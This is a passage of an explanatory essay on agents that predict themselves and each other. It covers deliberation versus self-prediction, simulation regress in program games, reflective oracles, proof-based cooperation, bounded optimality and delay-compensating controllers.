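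Spohn's simple reason is that these probabilities don't affect the choice, because the agent takes the option it likes best, however likely it was to do so. He and Levi also give arguments that measure probabilities by bets. For example, someone who would pay at most $45 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains assigns rain a probability of 0.45.

A person's willingness to bet on her own choice doesn't reveal how probable she thinks that choice is. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by the equivalent of $4. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and returns $15 if she orders red. She takes the bet and orders red, because the $5 gain more than makes up for the wine. A bet that costs $4 and returns $6 has the same odds, but she turns it down because she would gain only $2. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she stands to gain rather than on the odds.

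In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz replies that this reasoning assumes the diner is certain to order red once she has taken the bet. He accepts that bets can't measure the probability in the ordinary way, because the offer gives her a new reason to order red. But he concludes that this is a problem with the measurement and that the probability can still exist, just as water still has a temperature when a thermometer heats it and gives a wrong reading.

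In Levi's own argument, an agent must choose between a and b, prefers a, and is offered a bet that returns $100 if it chooses a. Choosing a and taking the bet is at least as good as choosing a alone, as long as the bet costs no more than $100. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $100, which corresponds to a probability of 1 that it will choose a. But an agent that is certain it will choose a no longer regards b as possible, so on Levi's view b is no longer an option. Only the best options would ever be available, so rules of rational choice would never exclude anything.

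Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, an agent that doubts whether it will choose an action might refuse an expensive bet that it will. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that there is no room for this doubt if the agent controls both the bet and the action. If it lacks that control, it isn't deliberating about the action. He adds that an agent could have probabilities for its own options without being incoherent, but they would be useless for deliberation.

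An agent's probabilities for its own choices do seem to have some uses, however. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by thinking less about unattractive options it is unlikely to take. He also mentions the well-known case of a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in whichever city Death's reliable appointment book predicts he will be. When he is inclined to flee to Aleppo, he expects Death there and would rather stay, but when he is inclined to stay, he would rather flee. His changing probabilities explain why his deliberation doesn't settle down. A causal agent that settled the state first would have the same trouble, because each forecast would give it a reason to act in a way that makes the forecast wrong.

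In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek asks why an agent's probabilities for his own actions should vanish when he starts to deliberate, since starting to deliberate isn't evidence about anything. He imagines someone who knows a great deal about an agent's situation and has probabilities for what it will do, and then discovers that he is that agent. It would be odd if the discovery erased those probabilities. Hájek also thinks a deliberating diner can reasonably judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

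The ban would also spread to other events. If Hájek knows that his wife will worry exactly when he chooses a holiday in Iraq over one in Italy, he can't have a probability for her worrying without having one for his choice. Rabinowicz gives the general formula. For the timed problem, it is

P(one box) = (P(full) − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01)

If the agent assigns probability 0.696 to the opaque box being full, it must also assign probability 0.7 to taking only that box. An agent that accepts Levi and Spohn's thesis therefore can't forecast the contents of the box while it deliberates.

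### What this means for the simulation

If Levi and Spohn are right, a simulation has to stop when it reaches the agent's decision and leave open everything that depends on it. For the timed problem, it would return two conditional forecasts, a 99% chance of a full box if the agent takes one box and a 1% chance if it takes both. If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, the simulation can continue past the decision by giving each choice a provisional probability. The agent could then use the combined forecast to decide, for example, whether to prepare a bag for a million dollars.

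In either case, the agent should rank its actions by what would happen given each one. The robot that weighted its two grasps by 0.7 and 0.3 would have made the wrong choice even if its estimate was reasonable. Rabinowicz points out that evidential decision theory does not need unconditional probabilities for actions if the agent has probabilities conditional on them.

Levi thinks this isn't always possible in Newcomb's problem, because a statement about a predictor's accuracy may give the wrong conditional probability. Suppose 99% of the agents for whom the predictor filled the box took only that box, and 99% of those for whom it left the box empty took both. If the predictor fills only 1% of boxes, then out of 10,000 agents, 99 take one box and find it full, and another 99 take one box and find it empty. An agent that takes one box therefore has a 50% chance of finding the million. To calculate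 this from the predictor's record, the agent needs a probability for the prediction, and by the formula above this commits it to a probability for its own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem.

His objection is weaker against the timed version. If the predictor's simulation is wrong 1% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, then the agent can derive the conditional forecasts from that error rate without knowing how often the predictor fills the box.

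The remaining disagreement may be partly about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the two sides often mean different things by "belief", "intention" and "prediction". James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, rejects Levi's thesis, but the paper finds nearly the same thesis in Joyce's account under another name. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests only the much weaker claim that it isn't always possible to predict a free agent's choice, even with full information and no randomness. One example is the robot that does the opposite of any forecast it receives, but such cases don't prevent the diner from making a good guess about which wine she'll choose.

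### Modelling oneself as another agent

The agent can use such guesses by modeling itself as if it were another agent. The idea in the essay on the five-and-ten problem came from a suggestion that the agent should reason about how a similar agent would act. A robot that already predicts people and other machines could use the same methods on itself. It could easily consider what a similar robot would get by taking the $5, because that robot's choice isn't the one it is trying to make.

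Predicting an agent's choices from its past behaviour works well when the agent isn't making those choices now. A robot can predict in this way what its reflex policy will do, or what its planner will choose next week, and even Levi would allow it. Such a prediction may also be more accurate than one based on the agent's intentions. If the robot's planner has overrun its time estimate on nine of its last ten problems, the robot should expect another overrun and simulate further ahead.

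An agent can't use an outside view to make its current choice, because that view only predicts what the agent will do. If the robot models a similar robot that always takes the $5, and copies it because that is what robots like itself do, it makes the same mistake as the agent with the spurious proof. It has to work out what the other robot would get by taking each note, which again requires inserting candidate actions.

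The agent also can't tell from the outside view how closely it is linked to the agent it imagines. In Newcomb's problem, the program that the predictor runs at 5 s is another copy of the agent. The agent takes both boxes if it treats that copy as a stranger whose choice is already fixed, but only one if it assumes that the copy will choose as it does. The second assumption is at least a correct prediction for an exact copy with the same input. The link to a merely similar agent may be much weaker, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how an agent should judge its strength.

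## Agents that simulate each other

Newcomb's predictor could finish its simulation because the simulated agent was not simulating the predictor in return. In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, Ruthenis asks what happens if an agent's environment contains other agents, some of which are modelling it, but doesn't pursue the question.

Suppose two equally fast robots observe each other at 0 s and both act at 1 s. To simulate the world up to 1 s, robot A has to know what robot B will do, so it runs B's program. B's program runs A's program, which runs B's again, and neither robot ever gets an answer. A robot modelling itself can often leave out the content of its thoughts and keep only the heat and noise, but A can't leave out the content of B's thoughts because it needs to know what B will choose.

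Even with unlimited computing power, two deterministic agents cannot always predict each other correctly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other correctly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. The first foresees that and chooses tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

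Game theorists study such cases as program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the code of the other player's program and then chooses an action. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, gives a simple example in an interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*). Each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. Each gets $3 if both give (cooperate), but only $1 if both take (defect). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns a player $1 more whatever the other does.

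Programs that can read each other's code can do better. In the 1980s, researchers proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program, so the pair is an equilibrium. The program doesn't need to simulate its opponent, but an extra space in one copy makes both defect. A program that responds to its opponent's behavior rather than the exact text of its code would be less fragile, but it has to avoid the regress.

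### Stopping at a fixed depth

A deadline ends the regress because each level of simulation takes time. If each level takes 10 ms and the robots have 0.2 s, they can go 20 levels deep. At the last level, a robot has no time to simulate anything and must assume an action.

The action assumed at the lowest level can by itself determine the outcome. If each level copies the action of the level below, both robots cooperate when the assumed action is "cooperate" and defect when it is "defect". In Matching Pennies, the result also depends on the number of levels if a player with no levels chooses heads and a player with n levels chooses the best response to an opponent with n − 1.

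| Levels | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

The pattern repeats every four levels, so the first player chooses heads with 20 levels and tails with 22. A 10% faster computer therefore reverses the player's choice without improving it. A player can rely on its simulation only if the opponent simulates exactly one level fewer, and this can't be true of both players.

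An opponent can also exploit a fixed depth. Suppose its program can read how many levels remain, and it cooperates when fewer than 20 remain but defects when all 20 remain. The other robot simulates it with 19 levels remaining, sees it cooperate, and cooperates as well. The opponent then defects and gets $4.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) uses randomness to end the chain of simulations. With a small probability, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs play each other, the chain eventually reaches a copy that cooperates without simulating, and every level above it then cooperates too.

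With e = 0.05, the chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 levels, counting the robot's own program as the first. At 10 ms a level, an average chain takes 0.2 s. But about 4.6% of chains (0.95^60) run past 60 levels and take more than 0.6 s. To finish 99.9% of the time, a robot has to allow for 135 levels, or 1.35 s.

The bottom level is still an assumption, but no copy of the program can use the number of levels left to determine whether it is the real one. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The bottom of the chain corresponds to the first round, and the real decision to the last. A player can't save its defection for the end, just as it couldn't in a repeated game that might end after any round.

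An opponent that defects with probability q gains $1 each time it defects, or q dollars on average. The robot running Oesterheld's program copies the defection with probability 0.95q, which costs the opponent $3. The opponent's average net loss is therefore 1.85q dollars, so it does best never to defect. An opponent that always defects averages $1.15, compared with $3 for one that always cooperates. Raising e to 0.2 would shorten the average chain to five levels, but an opponent that always defects would then average $1.60.

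Most of the computation in a long chain is wasted. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld suggests that a robot could first analyse the two programs. If it recognises that both are of this kind, it can draw the length of the chain at random without running the levels. It doesn't need the length in this game, because the answer is always to cooperate.

Oesterheld's program also cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, although it could earn $1 more by defecting. Filan sees this as a drawback, since most things, such as a water bottle, don't respond to predictions of what an agent will do. Oesterheld thinks whether it is a drawback depends on where the opponent came from. Someone who knows the theory might submit several programs, including one that always cooperates and some that cooperate only with opponents that treat that one well. An agent therefore needs to judge which parts of its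 environment are modelling it.

### More than two agents

If three robots each simulate the other two, the chain becomes a tree. With e = 0.05, each simulation starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the expected number at the tenth level is over 600. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that such a tree will probably never end. For this value of e, the chance that it ends is about 5%.

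A robot could simulate just one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong one. For example, it might punish B for defecting when B was only responding to a defection by C.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each robot determine its level before it simulates anyone. All the robots read the same list of random numbers, and a robot's level is how many numbers come before the first one smaller than e. A robot on level 0 acts without simulating. A robot on a higher level simulates all the programs, including its own, but removes numbers from the start of the list they receive. This puts them on lower levels, so the simulations must end. The robot also sees the whole history of simulated actions and can work out who defected first.

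The expected running time is still infinite for small e if the robots repeat simulations they have already run. But three robots need only three different simulations per level, so a robot that stores the results runs 57 simulations on average when e is 0.05. At 10 ms each, these take 0.57 s.

With a small enough e, these programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that some of these payoffs can't be sustained if each program has its own random numbers, even by a much broader class of simulating programs.

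In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, and the other two can prevent this only by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. A clever pirate runs off only when his level is high, so another pirate notices in simulation only if he is on an even higher level. Because the pirate who runs off risks losing only 1 piece to gain 4, the others must notice often enough to deter him. If pirate 1 runs off at a level he reaches three quarters of the time, pirate 2 must be on a higher level at least three quarters of the time. To deter pirate 2 from running off, pirate 1 must be on a still higher level at least as often, and so on forever. No choice of levels can satisfy this, because every simulation has to end at a finite level.

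Players don't need shared random numbers in the game with $1 and $3. Each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, and Cooper and colleagues recover the full range of outcomes for games of this kind without shared random numbers.

### Predictions that are all correct at once

An agent can also avoid the chain by looking for a fixed point, a set of predictions that stay correct when every agent acts on them. Matching Pennies has no fixed point that predicts a definite choice for each player, but it has one where each player chooses heads with probability 1/2, because neither player can then gain by favouring one side.

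Fallenstein and colleagues generalise this with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device mentioned earlier. An agent asks the oracle whether a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some value p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle needs this freedom because a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly 1/2, and the rule allows a random answer.

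An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be the values of their outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If action 1 is worth 0.8 on average and action 0 is worth 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, so the agent takes action 1. The outcomes may depend on other agents that use the same oracle, but no agent has to run another's program.

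In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the second player chooses heads with probability h, heads is worth h to the first player and tails is worth 1 − h, so the formula gives h, and the first player chooses heads if h is greater than 1/2. The second player does the reverse, so if the first chose heads more than half the time, the second would always choose tails. But then the first would always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. The only consistent outcome is that both choose heads with probability 1/2, so the oracle has to answer both players at random.

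Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist and that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has an oracle that produces it. Consistent predictions can still lead to a bad outcome for the agents. In the game with $1 and $3, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. These agents follow causal decision theory, so each treats the other's choice as fixed when it compares its own actions.

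No ordinary computer can implement such an oracle exactly, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses some that are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they approach the correct ones. In general the program can't tell how close it is, so a robot with a one-second deadline can't know whether to trust its current answer. The oracles also let agents have a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent's initial beliefs give some probability to how the others really behave. Agents that learn from repeated games then end up close to a Nash equilibrium. But this result depends on all the agents using the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify, according to the paper.

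### Proofs instead of simulations

A robot may be able to prove what another program will do without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will, and defect otherwise. Two of these programs cooperate when they play each other, rather than waiting for each other forever.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which also explains the mistake made by the agent choosing between $5 and $10. Take two copies of the program, and let S be the statement "both copies cooperate". If S has a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so S is true. The copies can prove that conditional from their own code, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove S. If the programs instead looked for a proof that both defect, defected when they found one and cooperated otherwise, then by the same argument both would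 defect.

This argument puts no limit on the length of the search. According to a 2021 note in the paper, versions of its results for limited computation had yet to be proved. For the basic case, Oesterheld cites Andrew Critch's 2019 proof that two such programs still cooperate when each searches only up to a certain length, as long as both limits are high enough, even if they differ. A robot without enough time to reach the necessary length would find no proof and defect.

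Proofs avoid the long random chains, since the work doesn't grow as e shrinks. However, Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a robot can simulate one without understanding it. Robots using the two methods can also cooperate with each other. If a robot with the proof-based program meets one with Oesterheld's, it can easily prove "if I cooperate, so will the other", because the other either cooperates outright or copies the first robot's choice. Oesterheld says that a version of the proof-based program that looks for a proof of this statement will therefore cooperate, and so will its opponent.

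### What changes when computation takes time

These models mostly ignore the time that computation takes. In a program game, payoffs depend on the actions chosen, not on how long the programs run, provided they finish. Cooper and colleagues assume that a program can instantly check whether a random number is below e. A reflective oracle answers any question in one step.

For robots, each level takes time, during which the world keeps moving. While they decide who should pick up a ball rolling at 2 m/s, it travels 40 cm during an average chain of 20 levels and 1.2 m during a chain of 60. With random stopping, a robot doesn't know in advance how long it will think, so it has to choose when to act before it starts, for example after 0.6 s, and wait if the chain ends sooner.

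The robot then needs a rule for the 4.6% of chains that are still running at 0.6 s. If the rule is to defect, at least one of two otherwise cooperative robots will defect in about 9% of their encounters. If the rule is to cooperate, an opponent can exploit it with a program that counts until just before the deadline and then defects. An equally fast robot couldn't finish simulating the count in time, so it would cooperate and the opponent would get $4. Defecting is the safer rule, though it makes a robot that simply ran out of time look as if it meant to defect.

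Time limits have already mattered in practice. Filan took part in a tournament of programs that could read each other's code, and the organisers disqualified programs that ran too long. He thinks simple text checks on the opponent's code were better than nothing for players who couldn't write a clever program under the rules.

### When one agent is faster

A robot with a faster computer may be able to simulate a slower robot before either has to act. If the slower robot thinks for 1 s and the faster one can run the slower one's program at ten times the speed, the simulation takes 0.1 s and leaves 0.9 s for planning a response. The faster robot also needs the slower one's code and observations, and the slower robot must not be trying to simulate the faster one in return.

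The slower robot can't simulate its opponent's whole second of thought in time. If the opponent's computer is ten times faster, the simulation would take at least 10 s. The slower robot can still use statistics from past encounters to predict what its opponent will do, as it can with its own planner, but the prediction becomes unreliable if the faster robot foresees how the slower one will use it.

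In Matching Pennies, a slower robot that is deterministic loses every time to a faster robot that finishes simulating it. The slower robot can defend itself by tossing a coin to choose its move just before it acts. Even if the faster robot knows the whole program, it can't predict the toss, so the slower robot wins half the time.

In other games, the slower robot can benefit from committing first. If two robots approach each other in a narrow aisle, the slower one might run a program that drives straight ahead whatever happens. The faster robot can work this out almost at once, and then its best response is to move aside. Its ability to predict gives it no advantage, because the slower robot's action doesn't depend on what the faster one does.

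Commitment can also help both sides. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles to $6, and player 2 can return $4 or keep everything. Suppose player 2, the slower robot, submits a program that always returns $4. The program doesn't simulate anyone, so player 1 can run it quickly. Player 1 runs it twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times.

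A single test would not be enough, because player 2 could gain by keeping everything with a small probability q. Player 1 would then send the money with probability 1 − q, and player 2 would receive (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars on average. For q = 0.25 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always being fair. With two tests, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which never exceeds $2. Player 2 therefore has no reason to cheat, and player 1 ends up with $4 instead of $3. This works only if player 2 can't replace its program after player 1 tests it.

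## Choosing a program instead of an action, and whether simulation is still needed

The players of a program game choose programs instead of actions, and Russell and Subramanian propose judging every agent by its program. For a robot, they ask which of the programs its computer can run would get the best results over the robot's working life, rather than which action is best when it has half a second left. Thinking time then needs no separate treatment, because a program that computes for too long makes the robot act too late and gets a low score.

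### Bounded optimality

Suppose a machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. At each step, the program receives an observation, the machine carries out a limited number of instructions, and an action comes out. If the program has not reached a decision, the action is to do nothing or to repeat the last one. Running l on M in an environment E therefore produces a complete history of the world, and a utility function gives that history a score, V(l, M, E). If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, V is the average score over the possible ones. A program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest score of all programs that M can run:

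l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E)

The definition does not mention prediction or stale observations. A program that plans a grasp for the ball's old position scores badly. It scores well if it plans for the position half a second later, but it scores just as well if it finds the right grasp by some other method.

Russell and Subramanian contrast this with perfect rationality, which picks the best mapping from observations to actions whether or not any machine could produce the actions in time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end picks perfect moves but loses on time. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, 2^(2^26), so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although nobody knows which. That program follows whatever stopping rule it contains, so it doesn't have to deliberate about how long to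 deliberate.

### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian find provably optimal programs for a simple mail-sorting machine, which reads the address on each letter and sends the letter to the right bin. It must sort each letter before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. It can send a letter it can't read to a reject bin. The machine's program is a list of recognition procedures that run one after another. When the next letter is due, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate procedure that has finished.

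If the arrival time of the next letter is known, the best program is the most accurate single procedure that finishes by then. If there is no deadline but each second of running time subtracts a fixed amount c from the score, the best program is the single procedure that maximizes accuracy minus c times running time. When the arrival time is random, a list of procedures can do better than any single one. Suppose a fast procedure takes 1 s and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes 5 s and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 s.

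| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fast procedure only | 54% |
| Slow procedure only | 45% |
| Slow, then fast | 45% |
| Fast, then slow | 66% |

Running the fast procedure first delays the slow one by a second, but it gives the machine a result to use if the next letter comes early. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks taking between 1 and 40 seconds. At the best letter rate, six per minute, the optimal list did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage was larger when arrival times varied more.

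The sorter is under time pressure, but its observations stay accurate because the address on an envelope doesn't change in five seconds. Russell and Subramanian define the quality of a procedure as the reward for carrying out its answer at the start of the episode. For a rolling ball, the designer would have to measure quality when the procedure finishes. A slow procedure that finds the perfect grasp for the ball's original position would then have a quality of almost zero.

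### Allowing a faster machine

The exact optimum depends on small details of the machine, so a slightly different processor may need a different program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V* be a program's worst score in environments of complexity n. A program l meets the standard if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀

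where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, l needs only a faster computer to match every rival in sufficiently complex environments. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare sorting algorithms and ignore constant factors.

The weaker standard makes it possible to build one program for many different deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 s, then the best for 2 s, 4 s, 8 s and so on, until a signal tells it to act. Suppose the signal comes after t seconds, where t is at least 1. The first procedure with a deadline of at least t has a deadline of less than 2t, and all the procedures up to and including that one take less than 4t in total on the original machine. A machine four times as fast finishes them before the signal, so the program's answer is at least as good as that of a program on the original machine that knew the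 deadline in advance.

If a robot simulates the ball at half its real speed, the simulation never catches up with the real ball. On a computer four times as fast, the robot would simulate at twice the real speed and its planning time would fall from 0.9 s to 0.225 s, so it could act after 0.45 s. A program could therefore meet the weaker standard and still never catch a ball on the computer it actually has. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such programs unless k were enormous, but for forward simulation even a small k, such as 4, can be too large.

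### AIXItl and space-time embedded agents

AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, also chooses among programs, but it does so while it is running. Hutter describes it in roughly these steps:

1. Before the first cycle, it goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its future reward.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
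3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that has not answered by then counts as promising no reward.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program that promises the most.

The result is at least as good as any program within these limits, judged by the expected reward that can be proved for each. But there may be 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t. Even with 20-bit programs and a limit of 1 ms for each, that is about 17 minutes, in which a ball at 2 m/s rolls 2 km. Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large. AIXItl limits how long each program can run, but in Hutter's theory the total time doesn't affect its choices, because the environment waits for each cycle to end.

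Orseau and Ring remove the cycles by letting the environment compute the agent. Let π be the contents of the agent's part of the world at one moment, such as a block of cells in the Game of Life, and let h be the history of those contents so far. The value of a history is

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γ u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

where the sum runs over all possible next contents π. Here ρ is the probability that the world produces them, hπ is the history with π added, u is its utility, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits that leads to the highest value.

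This formula needs no limit on thinking time, because the laws of the world determine how much the agent computes before a glider hits it. The formula also has no step at which the agent picks its best action. Once the initial program is in place, everything that follows is the world's computation, and Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever wrote the program makes a genuine choice.

| | What limits thinking | What the world does meanwhile |
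|---|---|---|
| AIXItl | t steps per candidate program in each cycle | waits |
| Bounded optimality | the speed of machine M | keeps moving |
| Space-time embedded intelligence | the laws of the world | keeps moving, and computes the agent |

Russell and Subramanian's machine M is also safe from the environment, whereas an agent in Orseau and Ring's framework can lose its memory or be destroyed. Such an agent can also improve the computer it runs on, which would shorten its thinking time. But Orseau and Ring admit that the framework may be a step backward for narrow tasks, because it hides the loop of observations and actions, which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. Using the framework also requires ρ, a description of how the whole world behaves, and they say we greatly lack insight into how our world behaves.

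### Who searches for the program?

This may seem only to pass the difficult problem to the designer, who has to search through 2^(2^26) possibilities to find a program for a robot that can't work out its best action in half a second.

But a designer can search before the ball starts to roll, and needs to search only once. A search that takes a million seconds, or about 12 days, averages one second per decision if the robot uses the program a million times, and none of that time makes an observation stale. The search is also manageable for some restricted kinds of program. For a mail sorter with 40 networks, the designer has about a trillion lists to consider, even counting only those that put the networks in order of increasing accuracy. When letters arrive at random at a constant average rate, Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best list in a number of steps roughly proportional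 to 40², or 1,600. They know of no method that is always this fast for arrival patterns in general.

The designer doesn't need perfect information either. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures that are each within ε of the best possible one, and estimates their quality with an error of at most ε_q. The resulting program then loses at most ε + 2ε_q compared with the optimum. The error ε_q counts twice because the designer may overestimate the program chosen and underestimate a better one. With ε = 0.01 and ε_q = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.05.

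This reply is convincing as long as the robot works in the kind of environment its designer prepared for. If someone moves it to a sloping table, its program may no longer work well, and it has to search for a new one while balls are rolling. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent whose program is too small to cover everything it might meet would have to rewrite that program as parts of it become obsolete.

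An agent that rewrites itself becomes its own designer, which brings back the difficulties of self-reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises a working paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They think Orseau and Ring's framework fits the real world better than the traditional one, but show that an agent can reason incorrectly if it treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In a model based on formal logic, such an agent may put off an important task forever because each version relies on a later one to do it.

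### Taking time out of the agent

The reader of *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* who described an agent as picking one physically possible policy also gives examples of physical constraints on the policy. It must give a single output for each input, and if the agent has several distant parts, no part may use information that could not have reached it yet.

The permitted policies are close to what Russell and Subramanian call the feasible agent functions, those that some program on M can produce at the right moments. The problem is the claim that the agent "must pick one". If the robot picks, doing so takes time and is itself part of the policy the robot is already following. If the designer picks, the claim is correct, but it still doesn't settle where the robot should reach.

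In the online essay *Against Time in Agent Models*, John Wentworth makes a different objection, to models in which the agent and the world each have a single state that updates at every tick of a common clock. His example comes from computer systems that do several things at once. Suppose a database entry is "foo", and a second storage place, the cache, is supposed to hold a copy. One process changes the entry to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Another reads the entry and then writes what it read to the cache. If the second process reads "foo" before the change but writes it after the first process has finished, the cache ends up with "foo" while the entry is "bar".

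The second process has acted on a stale observation. Each process's steps happen in a fixed order, but the order can vary between processes. Wentworth argues that no single timeline can represent this. The second process's reading isn't fixed as before or after either step of the first process, so a timeline would have to put it at the same time as both. That would make the two steps simultaneous, but one always follows the other.

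He therefore represents the world as a network of small computations, with arrows from each computation to those that use its result. Some events come before others, and some pairs have no order. An agent is a portion of this network, and its boundary is, as a first approximation, a set of computations that separates the inside from the outside. One commenter objected that ordinary causal networks don't allow the result to depend on the order in which computations run, but later wrote that this was probably a misunderstanding of the proposal.

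Wentworth's picture describes a robot with separate computers for its camera, planner and arm better than a single clock does. The thinking time is the delay along a path from a camera reading to a movement, and different paths may have different delays, as in Mirkin's example of a robot whose wheels react sooner than its arm. But the network still contains a ball whose position at the grasp depends on its earlier position and speed, and the planner has only those earlier values when it computes the grasp. Removing the common clock makes it harder to say what "the present" is, but the planner still has to allow for how the ball moves before the grasp.

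### Does every stabilising controller predict?

Under the definition of bounded optimality, a program can allow for the ball's movement without having a part that simulates it. However, a theorem in control theory suggests that prediction is hard to avoid. Mirkin and Raskin's *Every stabilizing dead-time controller has an observer-predictor-based structure* (2003) considers systems with a single delay in the feedback loop. It derives formulas that cover every controller that stabilises such a system, meaning that disturbances die away instead of growing. Each of these controllers has a structure built around a state estimator (an observer) and a predictor, like Kleinman's controller.

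The theorem assumes linear dynamics and one delay. Within those limits it applies very broadly, because almost any useful controller has to stabilise the system. In his course notes, Mirkin calls compensation for the delay "intrinsic to delayed dynamics" and a natural extension of the classical methods for systems without delay.

But a controller need not contain a predictor just because one appears in the mathematics. The system from the prediction formula had A = 1.1, a delay of three steps, and a disturbance that pushed the state from 0 to 10. A controller that only multiplies each stale observation by −0.2 stabilises this system without remembering its pending actions or computing a forecast. The state falls to 1.5 by step 12, swings to about −1.5, and stays within 1 of zero from step 23. The controller that used the full prediction formula was much faster, bringing the state to 0 at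 step 4.

The theorem covers the simple controller too. Formulas of this kind combine a fixed observer and predictor with an adjustable part, and engineers obtain all the different controllers by changing that part. The adjustable part can even cancel the predictor. If A is 0.9, for example, disturbances die away by themselves, so a controller that always outputs 0 counts as stabilising. An engineer can write this controller as a predictor plus a part that exactly cancels it, even though the controller doesn't predict anything.

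### Does every general agent contain a world-model?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result that avoids this weakness. Their theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, and it requires the agent's behaviour to reveal the actual probabilities p(s′ | s, a). They criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970, which many take to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, because it would count as a model even an agent that takes the same action in every state.

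The idea is to infer those probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the warehouse robot will try to move east ten times and must commit in advance to one of two goals. It prefers "at least 9 successes" to "at most 8", but prefers "at most 9" to "all 10". If it picks the more likely goal each time, the probability that a move succeeds must be between about 0.84 and 0.93. Longer sequences of moves narrow the range. Anyone who can ask the robot enough such questions can work out a number for this probability, even if the robot doesn't contain one.

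Let n be the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy determines an estimate of each probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.9, this gives

| Sub-goals n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
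|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
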